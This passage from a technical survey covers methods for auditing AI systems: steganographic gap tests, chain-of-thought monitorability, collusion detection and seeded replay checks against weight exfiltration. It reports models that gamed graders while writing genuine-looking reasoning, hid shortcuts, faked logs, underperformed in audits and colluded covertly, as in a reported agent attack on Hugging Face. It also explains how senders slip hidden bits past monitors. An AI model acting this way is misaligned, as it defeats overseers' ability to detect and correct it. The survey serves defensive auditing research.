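The test by Anwar and colleagues described earlier avoids the need for a reference by comparing how much a text helps a receiver, which may know the code, with how much it helps a trusted model that does not. Each model attempts a task with and without the text. If X is the task, Y the correct answer, Z the text and U the best score a reader can achieve, then:

gain = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

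steganographic gap = receiver's gain − trusted model's gain

normalised gap = 1 − (trusted model's gain ÷ receiver's gain)

A normalised gap of 0 means the text helps both models equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver. For encoded reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers created the gap artificially. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote reasoning for 1,320 school mathematics problems, 1,000 harder multiple-choice questions and 400 puzzles about coin flips. The trusted model was identical but was given a copy of the reasoning with some of the words enciphered by a simple cipher. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

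A more realistic experiment used models that had learned codewords during training. One version used two codewords for heads and tails, another used four, and a third reasoned in plain language. The gains below are percentage-point increases in accuracy on the coin-flip puzzles. In the first and third rows, the trusted model's gain is derived from the other two figures.

| Receiver | Trusted model | Receiver's gain | Trusted model's gain | Normalised gap |
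|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain language | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain language | 50 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Plain language | Plain language | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

The trusted model lacked two of the receiver's codewords in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps differ widely. A model that already knew two codewords could apparently use the text well despite the unfamiliar ones. The gap therefore measures how well a particular reader can use coded text, and it cannot be calculated by counting codewords.

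The third experiment came closest to the threat that worries auditors. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning about programs that contained a secret trigger. They tested whether the model could recover the trigger from its own reasoning better than trusted models could. The gap grew with the amount of training for every trusted model they used.

An auditor needs more tasks to detect a smaller gap. The gap combines four accuracies, and with one answer per task, each has a variance of at most 1/(4n) for n tasks. If the errors are independent, the variance of the gap is at most 1/n. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of g at the 5% significance level needs at most about 7.85/g² tasks. By this bound, detecting the 48-point gap in the first row of the table takes about 35 tasks, and the 15-point gap in the second row takes about 350.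 A gap of 5 points takes about 3,100, and a gap of 1 point about 78,500.

In most of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling five reasoning texts for each question and ten answers for each text. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions. The normalised gap is more sensitive to error when the receiver's gain is small. If the receiver gains 11 points, an error of 5 points in the trusted model's gain moves the normalised gap by 0.45.

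The better a message is hidden from statistical tests, the larger the gap can be. Suppose the task is to say whether a text hides a message, half the texts do, and the receiver always answers correctly. The receiver then gains 50 percentage points over guessing, while the best possible trusted model gains only half the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. The normalised gap is 1 minus that distance, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the message is perfectly hidden. But to measure the gap, the auditor needs a working copy of the receiver, texts that can be replayed to both models, and a task on which the hidden content makes an immediate, measurable difference.

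### Choosing the task and the trusted model

The same text can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap for finding the answer stayed near zero because the numbers were enough. They had also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the texts. The gap for spotting those remarks rose sharply as they enciphered more words, so an auditor who tested only the mathematics would have missed the remarks.

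The choice of trusted model matters as much. If it is weaker than the receiver, it may fail to use openly available information, which creates a gap even when the text hides no information. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A reader who understands the measurement is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader who ignores it, a gap of 19 points. A weak trusted model can also benefit more than the receiver from plain text, because it has more to learn, and this produces a negative gap.

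Matching general ability isn't enough either. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, trusted models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may partly share a way of reading the cipher, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards limited their performance. On the coin-flip puzzles, letting the trusted model reason for longer also narrowed the gap, and the model more often worked out explicitly what the codewords meant. An auditor who gives the trusted model too little time to reason will therefore overestimate how well a message is hidden.

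A text can also depend on a secret without producing a gap in accuracy between the trained and untrained models. The team trained a model to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, in a setting where nationality decided the outcome. The model learned to use a negative tone for applicants of one nationality and a positive tone for those of the other. The trained model and the untrained base model both predicted the decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, so the method detected no hidden code. It classifies tone as an open signal because any capable reader can use it. However, neither model could extract the nationality itself from the summaries, even though training had made the summaries depend on it.

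Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks is enough to detect every hidden message. A sender can always encrypt a message that is irrelevant to every task on the list, so the gap is exactly zero on all of them. A watermark that identifies the provider is a harmless example. Adding tasks never makes it easier for a sender to avoid detection.

A message can also be useless until some other fact is known. Suppose the hidden bit is the correct answer when a switch is off and the opposite when it is on, and both positions are equally likely. A receiver who can't see the switch learns nothing from the bit. If the audit leaves out the switch but the real environment includes it, the gap will be zero in the audit and positive in use. The switch could be whether the model is being tested.

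A receiver that recognises the audit could also perform badly on purpose, which would lower its gain and close the gap. A gap of zero therefore sets no upper limit on hidden information, although a positive gap with a well-matched trusted model is good evidence that a text contains something only the receiver can use.

### How much reasoning can tell a monitor

Developers mostly read a model's reasoning to learn about its actions, for example whether a program it wrote solves the problem or merely tricks the tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much the reasoning can help. They compare the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with that of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. If X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property of interest, the improvement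 δ satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information, in nats, between the property and the reasoning once the prompt is known. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about whether a program cheats, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. To rule out an improvement of more than 5 points in this way, an auditor would have to show that the mutual information is below 0.00125 nats, or about 0.002 bits.

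Reasoning can be closely tied to what a model does and still be useless to a monitor. The information that reasoning carries about the whole output, O, splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

All of the information may lie in the second part. For instance, the reasoning might determine which functions a program will use while containing no information about whether the program cheats. The total must be positive for a monitor to gain anything, but a large total doesn't guarantee a gain. A model that needs to reason in writing therefore won't necessarily reveal its intentions by doing so.

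Anwar, Bakker and colleagues identify two reasons that real monitors also fall short of the ideal. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning, and is large when the reasoning is encoded. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output even when it can predict that output, as when a plausible excuse misleads it. If the two sum to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal. They expect the elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which are not yet good at encoded reasoning.

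If the monitor is the same model that wrote the reasoning, the information gap is zero. This matches an earlier finding by Stickland and Korbak that a model trained to write in code is its own best monitor. The auditor then depends on that model to judge its own behaviour honestly, and any failure to do so counts as elicitation error.

The researchers also tried to train models to keep their reasoning informative. In one setting, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two visible tests, while a third, hidden test checked whether the program worked. In another, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved difficult mathematics problems, and the grader accepted any negative number as correct. When part of the reward came from satisfying a monitor, the Qwen model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the grader's flaw. An extra reward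 for mutual information between reasoning and output reduced this behaviour. In some experiments, reasoning became less informative when the reward did not depend on it.

Their reward estimates mutual information by comparing an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across 16 pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. Like the contrastive estimates described earlier, this estimate has a ceiling, which here is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. That is enough for training, which only requires comparing how informative different pieces of reasoning are, but it is too low to measure the information in a long hidden message.

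### Shortcuts left out of the text

All these methods need the relevant information to be somewhere in the text, but models sometimes leave it out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The apparent cause was a general bias towards one answer, which the arguments did not mention. The rate reached 13% for some models in production at the time, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. Each argument may look sound on its own, so an auditor has to compare the two answers to find the contradiction.

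Training can make such omissions more common. Google analysed a small existing run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

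A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

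The figures do not establish that this was encoded reasoning, because the model may have just stopped writing about its shortcuts. In that case there is no code to find, and neither a larger sample of reasoning nor a better estimator would help. However, an auditor who can inspect the solutions needs very few samples. Checking whether the reasoning mentions each of about 44 known shortcuts from the start of training and 44 from the end gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11.2% to 36.4% at the 5% level.

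## Evidence on detecting covert coordination between agents

When several agents act together, any one agent's output may contain no evidence of it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. The auditor therefore has to check whether one agent's actions depend on another's in a way that their assigned work does not explain.

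### Testing whether two agents are independent

Suppose two companies each have a purchasing agent that picks one of four suppliers in every round. In 20% of rounds, the agents secretly follow a shared random schedule and pick the same supplier. In the other rounds, each picks at random. Each agent still uses every supplier 25% of the time, so no number of samples from one agent would reveal the scheme. But the two agents agree in 40% of rounds, whereas independent agents would agree in 25%.

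Two variables are independent if the probability of every pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. The agents' choices are 0.15 away from independence in total variation and have about 0.08 bits of mutual information per round. An auditor who suspects the agents are matching each other can count how often they agree, which takes about 100 rounds for error rates of 5%. An auditor with no pattern in mind can run a chi-squared test on the frequencies of all 16 pairs, which takes about 200 rounds. If the agents coordinated in only 2% of rounds, both tests would need roughly 100 times as many rounds.

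For two variables with n and m possible values, where n is the larger, Diakonikolas and Kane proved in 2016 that the number of samples needed to detect a distance of ε from independence grows as the larger of

√(nm)/ε² and n^(2/3) · m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3).

Here one sample is a pair of values from the same round. The table uses ε = 0.1 and omits constants.

| What the auditor compares | n and m | Samples |
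|---|---|---|
| Two choices among four suppliers | 4 and 4 | 400 |
| One token from one agent, a yes-or-no decision by the other | 128,256 and 2 | 69,000 |
| One token from each agent | 128,256 and 128,256 | 12.8 million |

As with identity testing, an auditor can't collect enough samples to test whole messages, so in practice the auditor has to sort messages into a few categories or compare the agents' decisions. A positive result shows that the agents are dependent, but the auditor still can't claim that they share more bits than the ceiling on certified mutual information allows.

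A permutation test sets the alarm threshold without any formula for what chance would produce:

1. Count the rounds in which the two agents agree, or compute another measure of dependence.
2. Keep the first agent's choices in order, shuffle the second agent's choices among the rounds, and compute the measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real value is among the 50 highest of the 1,000.

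Shuffling preserves how often each agent makes each choice but removes any link between the two agents' choices. Over 200 rounds, the shuffled data would show about 50 agreements, give or take 6, while the colluding agents would show about 80. The false positive rate is at most 5% for any number of rounds, provided the order of the rounds would not matter if the agents were honest. That condition fails if, for example, both agents become more cautious over the year.

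### Why honest agents also look dependent

Honest agents' choices can be correlated because the agents often respond to the same circumstances. Suppose half the orders are for chemicals, which only the first two suppliers sell, and half are for steel, which only the other two sell. Two honest agents that handle the same orders and pick at random between the suitable suppliers will agree in 50% of rounds, more often than the colluding pair above. A chi-squared test would usually raise a false alarm after about two dozen rounds.

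The auditor can fix this by shuffling only within each kind of order, which tests whether the agents are independent given the task. This requires several rounds of each kind. If every task is unique, there is nothing to shuffle, and the auditor has to rerun the agents on the same task.

Two copies of a model share the same training, so if they receive the same prompts, their outputs will be correlated across those prompts even if they never communicate. If the auditor repeats one prompt many times, with separate contexts and random seeds, the outputs of honest copies should be independent.

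Conditioning on too much can hide real coordination. If two purchasing agents have agreed to favour one supplier on even-numbered orders, an auditor who compares only rounds with the same order number will find no dependence. The same happens if both agents always make the same harmful choice on a given prompt, because a choice that never varies is independent of everything. In these cases the auditor needs a control group of agents that do the same work without the suspected agreement.

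### Tests that read messages and actions

Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) is the closest work to the independence tests above. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as combining several text-based tests over repeated runs of a fixed group of agents. It needs only the agents' traces, not access to the models. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Tailor's method was designed for colluders that have no tools and vary their code only within a fixed family. The results of *Audit the Whisper* therefore cannot show that the method would catch a code from outside that family.

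The *Steganalysis* paper proposes to close this gap with a detector designed for colluders who keep rewriting their code. One test shuffles the agents' identities, since it should not matter which honest agent holds which position. The detector would also look for dependence in the timing of messages and the order of tool calls. But the paper's results are placeholders, so it describes the problem without providing evidence that the detector works.

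*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what coordination achieves. Its agents divide up work, such as software tasks or hospital patients, under a known scoring rule. An agent's regret is the best score it could have had, with the other agents' actions held fixed, minus the score it got. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. The auditor needs the logged actions, the scoring rule and a list of suspects. With six agents and no list, there would be 57 possible groups of two or more to check.

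In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. The control runs had no private channel but used the same prompts and the same 10 random seeds for each of 19 models. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its average rating was 0.51 higher with the private channel (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage was 0.31 higher (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment did not show that the agents' actions changed. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, and at least that many would rise by chance about a third of the time.

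Nakamura and colleagues then ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 seeds and found a significant rise in advantage. This is weaker evidence because they chose the model for its already high rise. The average rise was only 0.29 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time with a one-sided 5% test takes about 74 paired runs, so 10 seeds per model were far too few to judge models individually. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel.

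Regret does not depend on which code the agents use, so an auditor can use it even when the code is unfamiliar. But the auditor has to measure the right kind of regret. In the hospital setting, the researchers told some coalitions to help themselves without lowering the overall score. When the coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, so an auditor who watched only total performance would have missed the coalition.

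### Tests that read activations

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Their method requires activations from every agent, which rules out agents that run on another company's closed models. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

- **Core** has 100 runs in which four agents debate and vote. In half of them, two agents collude through a private channel.
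- **Transfer** has 72 runs of different tasks, such as sabotaging a code review.
- **Stego** has 40 runs of blackjack. In half of them, one player hides the card count in table talk and another uses it to set bets. The agents invent a new code for each of the 20 colluding games.

The researchers trained the probes only on Core. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a colluding run above an honest one, where 0.5 is random guessing. On Stego, the best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, so the results carried over to unseen codes. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, detected 11 of the 20 colluding games.

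Collusion was harder to detect in Transfer, where the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs on one Llama model at a false positive rate of 1%. The 1% false positive rate is itself uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, and no false alarms in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. Stego has 20 honest games, so the corresponding limit is 14%.

These experiments also have a version of the shared-prompt problem. The researchers told every colluder, and no honest agent, to collude, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some of their agents refused an instruction to collude, and others coordinated privately for honest reasons. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46.

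They also scored each discussion before the vote. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option scores 0.990, so a high score at that stage means little. The table gives the pre-vote results for 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 discussions without collusion, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on NARCBench | Activations | 7% |
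| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Best language-model judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents free to join or refuse | Activations | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | Activations | 86% |

The 86% overstates how well the probe detects collusion, because the probe had mostly been recognising the instruction and the note that told refusers to decline. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe in the row above was trained on agents that all had the same prompt, so it could not rely on the instruction. It did better, scoring 0.73, but it missed more than half of the attempts, and its worst false alarms were honest agents coordinating in private.

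Text-based detectors did badly largely because the evidence was not in the text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught 5% of all attempts and none of these silent ones.

The same objection weakens the Stego result, since only the colluding players had instructions to collude. The probes may have worked on new codes because they detected that an agent had a secret assignment, whatever code it used. The NARCBench methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on collusion that nobody had requested. That test used 480 rounds in which two agents could approve work they had been unable to check, and Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded or just judged badly. Only 2 of the 229 rounds they counted as collusive contained an open statement of collusion. Mohsin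 and Rahman tested their own probe on other episodes from the same kind of task, in which the agents discussed collusion openly. The probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-count classifier scored 0.89.

### The July 2026 message board

The largest known case of covert coordination was discovered without any of these methods. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used a shared software repository as a message board. By July 13, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

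*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the attack was discovered, based on OpenAI's report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an internal OpenAI tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls to the company's systems, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The discovery therefore came from the damage and a security alert, about a week after the attack peaked.

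Reading a random sample of transcripts could have revealed the board earlier. If OpenAI started 30,000 agents, 4% of them used the board, and a sample of 74 complete transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one user. The same chance would have required 49 transcripts if there were 20,000 agents, and 224 if there were 90,000. One user's transcript would probably have been enough, because the agents wrote about the board openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" The agents were supposed to be isolated, so a single message from another agent would have proved that the isolation had failed, without a permutation test or a control group.

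Reading the sample would have been a lot of work, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It would also have revealed little about how the agents were organised. A sample of 74 from 30,000 agents includes about 0.25% of the agents but only about six in a million of the possible pairs, so it would almost never include both sides of a conversation. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the organisation by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Of 30 board users they picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. They had about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had found most of these by searching for the board's name, which is possible only once someone knows that the board exists.

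The case is weak evidence about hidden codes, since these agents wrote in abbreviated but readable English. When they concealed their actions, they were trying to fool the benchmark's automated scorer. Some learned to make the log show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who searches logs for coordination therefore also needs to check that the logs are genuine.

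## Verifying outputs by replaying them with recorded seeds

If a service records the random seed behind each reply, an auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check whether honest sampling would have produced that reply. The auditor doesn't have to estimate a distribution, because the seed makes the sampling reproducible.

Many serving programs, including vLLM, pick tokens with the Gumbel-max trick. The program uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Certainly" 40%, and the seed produces 0.20 for "Sure" and 1.10 for "Certainly". The totals are −0.31 and 0.18, so an honest server has to write "Certainly". Without the seed, an auditor would have to accept either word, and a sender could hide up to 0.97 bits in the choice.

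Rounding errors make the totals vary slightly from run to run. If the second random number had been 0.61 instead of 1.10, the totals would have been less than 0.01 apart, and an honest server might have written either word. Servers could avoid this by fixing how they batch requests, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues report in *LLM-42* that this would severely reduce the number of requests a server can handle.

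Such near-ties are uncommon. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, requested 1,000 replies from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same prompt and seed. At about 95% of the points they compared, all replies that had been identical up to that point continued with the same token. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

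### The check, step by step

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check for a server that an attacker has taken over. The attacker wants to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies to an accomplice. The check has five steps:

1. A separate machine logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. A trusted verification server picks logged replies at random.
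3. It feeds each prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the next-token probabilities at every position. Each position uses the text that the service actually sent, so one mismatch does not throw off the rest.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and estimates how likely each logged token was, given the seed and ordinary rounding noise. This is the fixed-seed likelihood.
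5. It flags tokens whose likelihood is below a threshold.

The single pass processes tokens roughly three to five times as fast as generating them.

For Gumbel-max sampling, a simple version of the likelihood is Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the gap between the highest total and the logged token's total, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the log contains "Sure" in both versions of the example. The likelihood is about 38% with the near-tie, so the token passes, but it is below 10^−260 with the original random numbers.

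The choice of σ strongly affects which tokens pass. With a threshold of e^−5, or 0.67%, a token passes if its gap is at most about 3.5σ. This cutoff is 0.035 for σ = 0.01 and 3.5 for σ = 1, and the larger cutoff would let "Sure" pass in both cases.

### How much a passing reply can carry

If N different replies to a prompt would pass the check, a sender who wants to avoid detection can choose among only N messages. The hidden information is therefore limited to

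I(secret; reply | prompt, seed) ≤ log₂ N.

Ten near-ties with two acceptable tokens each would allow 2^10 replies, or 10 bits. Rinberg and colleagues also prove that if the attacker has to send n random bits without being flagged, the accomplice's chance of recovering all of them exceeds that of a blind guess by at most (N − 1)/2^n, where N is the number of replies that would pass. For a 128-bit key and 2^10 passing replies, this bound is less than 1 in 2^118.

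Nobody can list all the passing replies, so the researchers measure the limit one position at a time. If A_t is the set of tokens that would pass at position t, given the text so far, the reply can carry at most

Σ log₂ |A_t| bits.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate this sum along honest replies, but an attacker can steer towards text with more near-ties. Suppose a two-token reply can begin with A or B, only one token passes after A, and four pass after B. An honest reply that begins with A gives a sum of 1 bit. Five replies pass in total, so the true limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Rinberg and colleagues say they do not know how many near-ties an attacker could create with carefully chosen prompts.

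Keeping the seed from the receiver lowers the limit further. Rinberg and colleagues model text in which 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. A receiver who knows the seed can find those positions and read 0.02 bits per token on average, so a 128-bit key takes 6,400 tokens. For a receiver without the seed, the other 98% of positions act as noise. If that noise behaves like fair coin flips, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives about 0.0003 bits per token, and the same key takes about 440,000 tokens. The formula in the paper's theorem gives 0.86 bits per token, apparently because it counts the noisy positions as always wrong rather than wrong half the time.

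### The 200-fold slowdown

The team tested the check on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. To reduce false alarms, they added a second criterion, the token's rank among the model's unperturbed predictions. A low-likelihood token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight, and "dangerous" otherwise.

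For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper reports that less than 0.5% of the information an attacker could otherwise send gets through, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. For the other three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE), it gives only curves of leakage against false positives. It also reports that smaller models tend to leak slightly more at the same false positive rate, and that longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, make the check slightly less effective.

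The paper gives its false positive rate as 10^−2 (1%) in the abstract but as 10^−2 per cent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. An honest reply of 500 tokens would contain five false flags on average at the higher rate, whereas only about one such reply in 20 would contain any at the lower rate. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, which supports the lower figure. A later test in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) also supports it. The results for Llama-3.2-3B imply that about four of 250 honest replies contained a dangerous token, so roughly 0.008% of all tokens were dangerous.

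The units in the traffic example are also inconsistent. In that example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through "1000Gb" of daily traffic takes about one day without the check and over 200 days with it. Taken literally, "1000Gb" is 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and over 1,600 with it. "Gb" probably means gigabytes here, since another calculation in the paper assumes 1 terabyte a day. Under either reading, the theft takes over 200 times as long with the check.

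The ratio depends on how much the attacker could have sent without the check. Rinberg and colleagues appear to compare with an attacker who can use the whole vocabulary freely, at about 17 bits per token, so 0.5% is about 0.09 bits. But that attacker's replies would be gibberish. An attacker who wanted the replies to look normal would be limited by the entropy of ordinary text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cross-entropy of 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, per token for the same model on other prompts. Against this attacker, the check reduces the limit by a factor of only four or five. At 0.09 bits per token, a 128-bit key still fits into three replies of 500 tokens.

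The 0.5% figure also assumes that suspicious tokens stay as rare as they are in honest text. With a rank cut-off of eight, the calculation counts each suspicious token as 3 bits. If the auditor raises an alarm only for dangerous tokens, an attacker can use suspicious tokens at every position and send about 3 bits per token, or 17% of the original capacity. The auditor therefore has to count suspicious tokens too.

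### How many tokens expose an altered model

Karvonen and colleagues use the same kind of replay to detect errors and cheaper substitutes. Their basic score is the gap Δ, capped and then averaged over many tokens. The table gives the probability that a batch of altered tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher than an honest batch of the same size. The honest batches come from several hardware set-ups.

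| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.9776 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.8317 | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The test can detect 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, which may be a single reply. An auditor who can tolerate few false alarms needs more tokens. For false positive rates below 1%, the score fell to 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.0000 at 1,000 tokens. The method also detected 8-bit weights, which the black-box tests of live services often missed, within a few thousand tokens.

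One of the planted faults resembles a hidden message. In 1% of positions, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging all the gaps did not reveal this fault, but averaging only the largest ones perfectly separated batches of 10,000 tokens with the fault from batches without it. In the earlier example, an auditor without seeds needed about 108,000 tokens to detect a 1% disturbance, even knowing which tokens the sender favoured.

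An auditor needs many tokens because most carry no evidence. Even with the wrong seed, 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched the replay because the model had assigned them probabilities near 1. Honest replays matched on 95% to almost 100% of tokens, depending on how similar the replay's hardware and software were to the original's.

An auditor can detect altered weights much faster if the service also records activation fingerprints. At each position, the server multiplies the model's internal activations by a fixed random matrix to get a short list of numbers, and the verifier compares this list with its own. Two tokens were enough to reach 0.9997 for 4-bit weights. But fingerprints do not help against a sender who tampers only with sampling. They prove only that the model processed the text, so such a sender can write any text, run the genuine model over it and record valid fingerprints.

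Few services offer recorded seeds to outsiders. At temperature zero, an auditor doesn't need them, because an honest server always picks the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. Two matched their advertised set-ups closely, and at least two of the other three were using an older prompt format. But a dishonest service could behave properly at temperature zero and cheat on other requests. With recorded seeds, an auditor can check any logged request after the fact, as the 2026 conference abstract of *DiFR* points out.

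### Adding up weak evidence

A patient sender can make its mismatches look like honest ones by using only near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues leave each operator to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token, with σ = 1 and a rank cut-off of eight. Over 250 replies, the rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams for every model. It never detected a sender who hid data in the model's top choices without knowing the seed, because those tokens were suspicious but not dangerous.

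Their own method scores whole replies. It records whether each reply contains a mismatch with a gap above a set size, and compares how often this happens with the rate in trusted traffic. The evidence starts at 1, rises after a reply with such a mismatch and falls after one without. The method averages the evidence over seven gap sizes. If the service is honest, the expected evidence never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the trusted rates limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

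This method caught a sender who did not know the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. A sender who knew the seed could stick to near-ties and was much harder to catch. The last two columns of the table give the highest rate at which that sender hid data and the share of streams caught within 250 replies.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest replies with a mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught |
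|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. Small rounding errors may change which parts they use, though four models are too few to establish that this causes the extra mismatches. Whatever the cause, a sender can make deliberate changes that pass as noise. In 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 70,000 tokens), the sender could hide about 2,100 bits without raising an alarm, enough for sixteen 128-bit keys.

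Even the sender without the seed could leak a key before being caught. On the same model, that sender hid about 0.12 bits per token, or about 34 bits per reply if the replies were similar in length. Four replies would be enough to leak a 128-bit key, and the median alarm came after 14. The bit counts are estimates of capacity, since the researchers did not measure decoded messages. Their decoders also need the service to return probabilities for the top candidates, and some commercial services do not return them. A sender could still use a slower code that works from the text alone.

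### Replaying a random fraction

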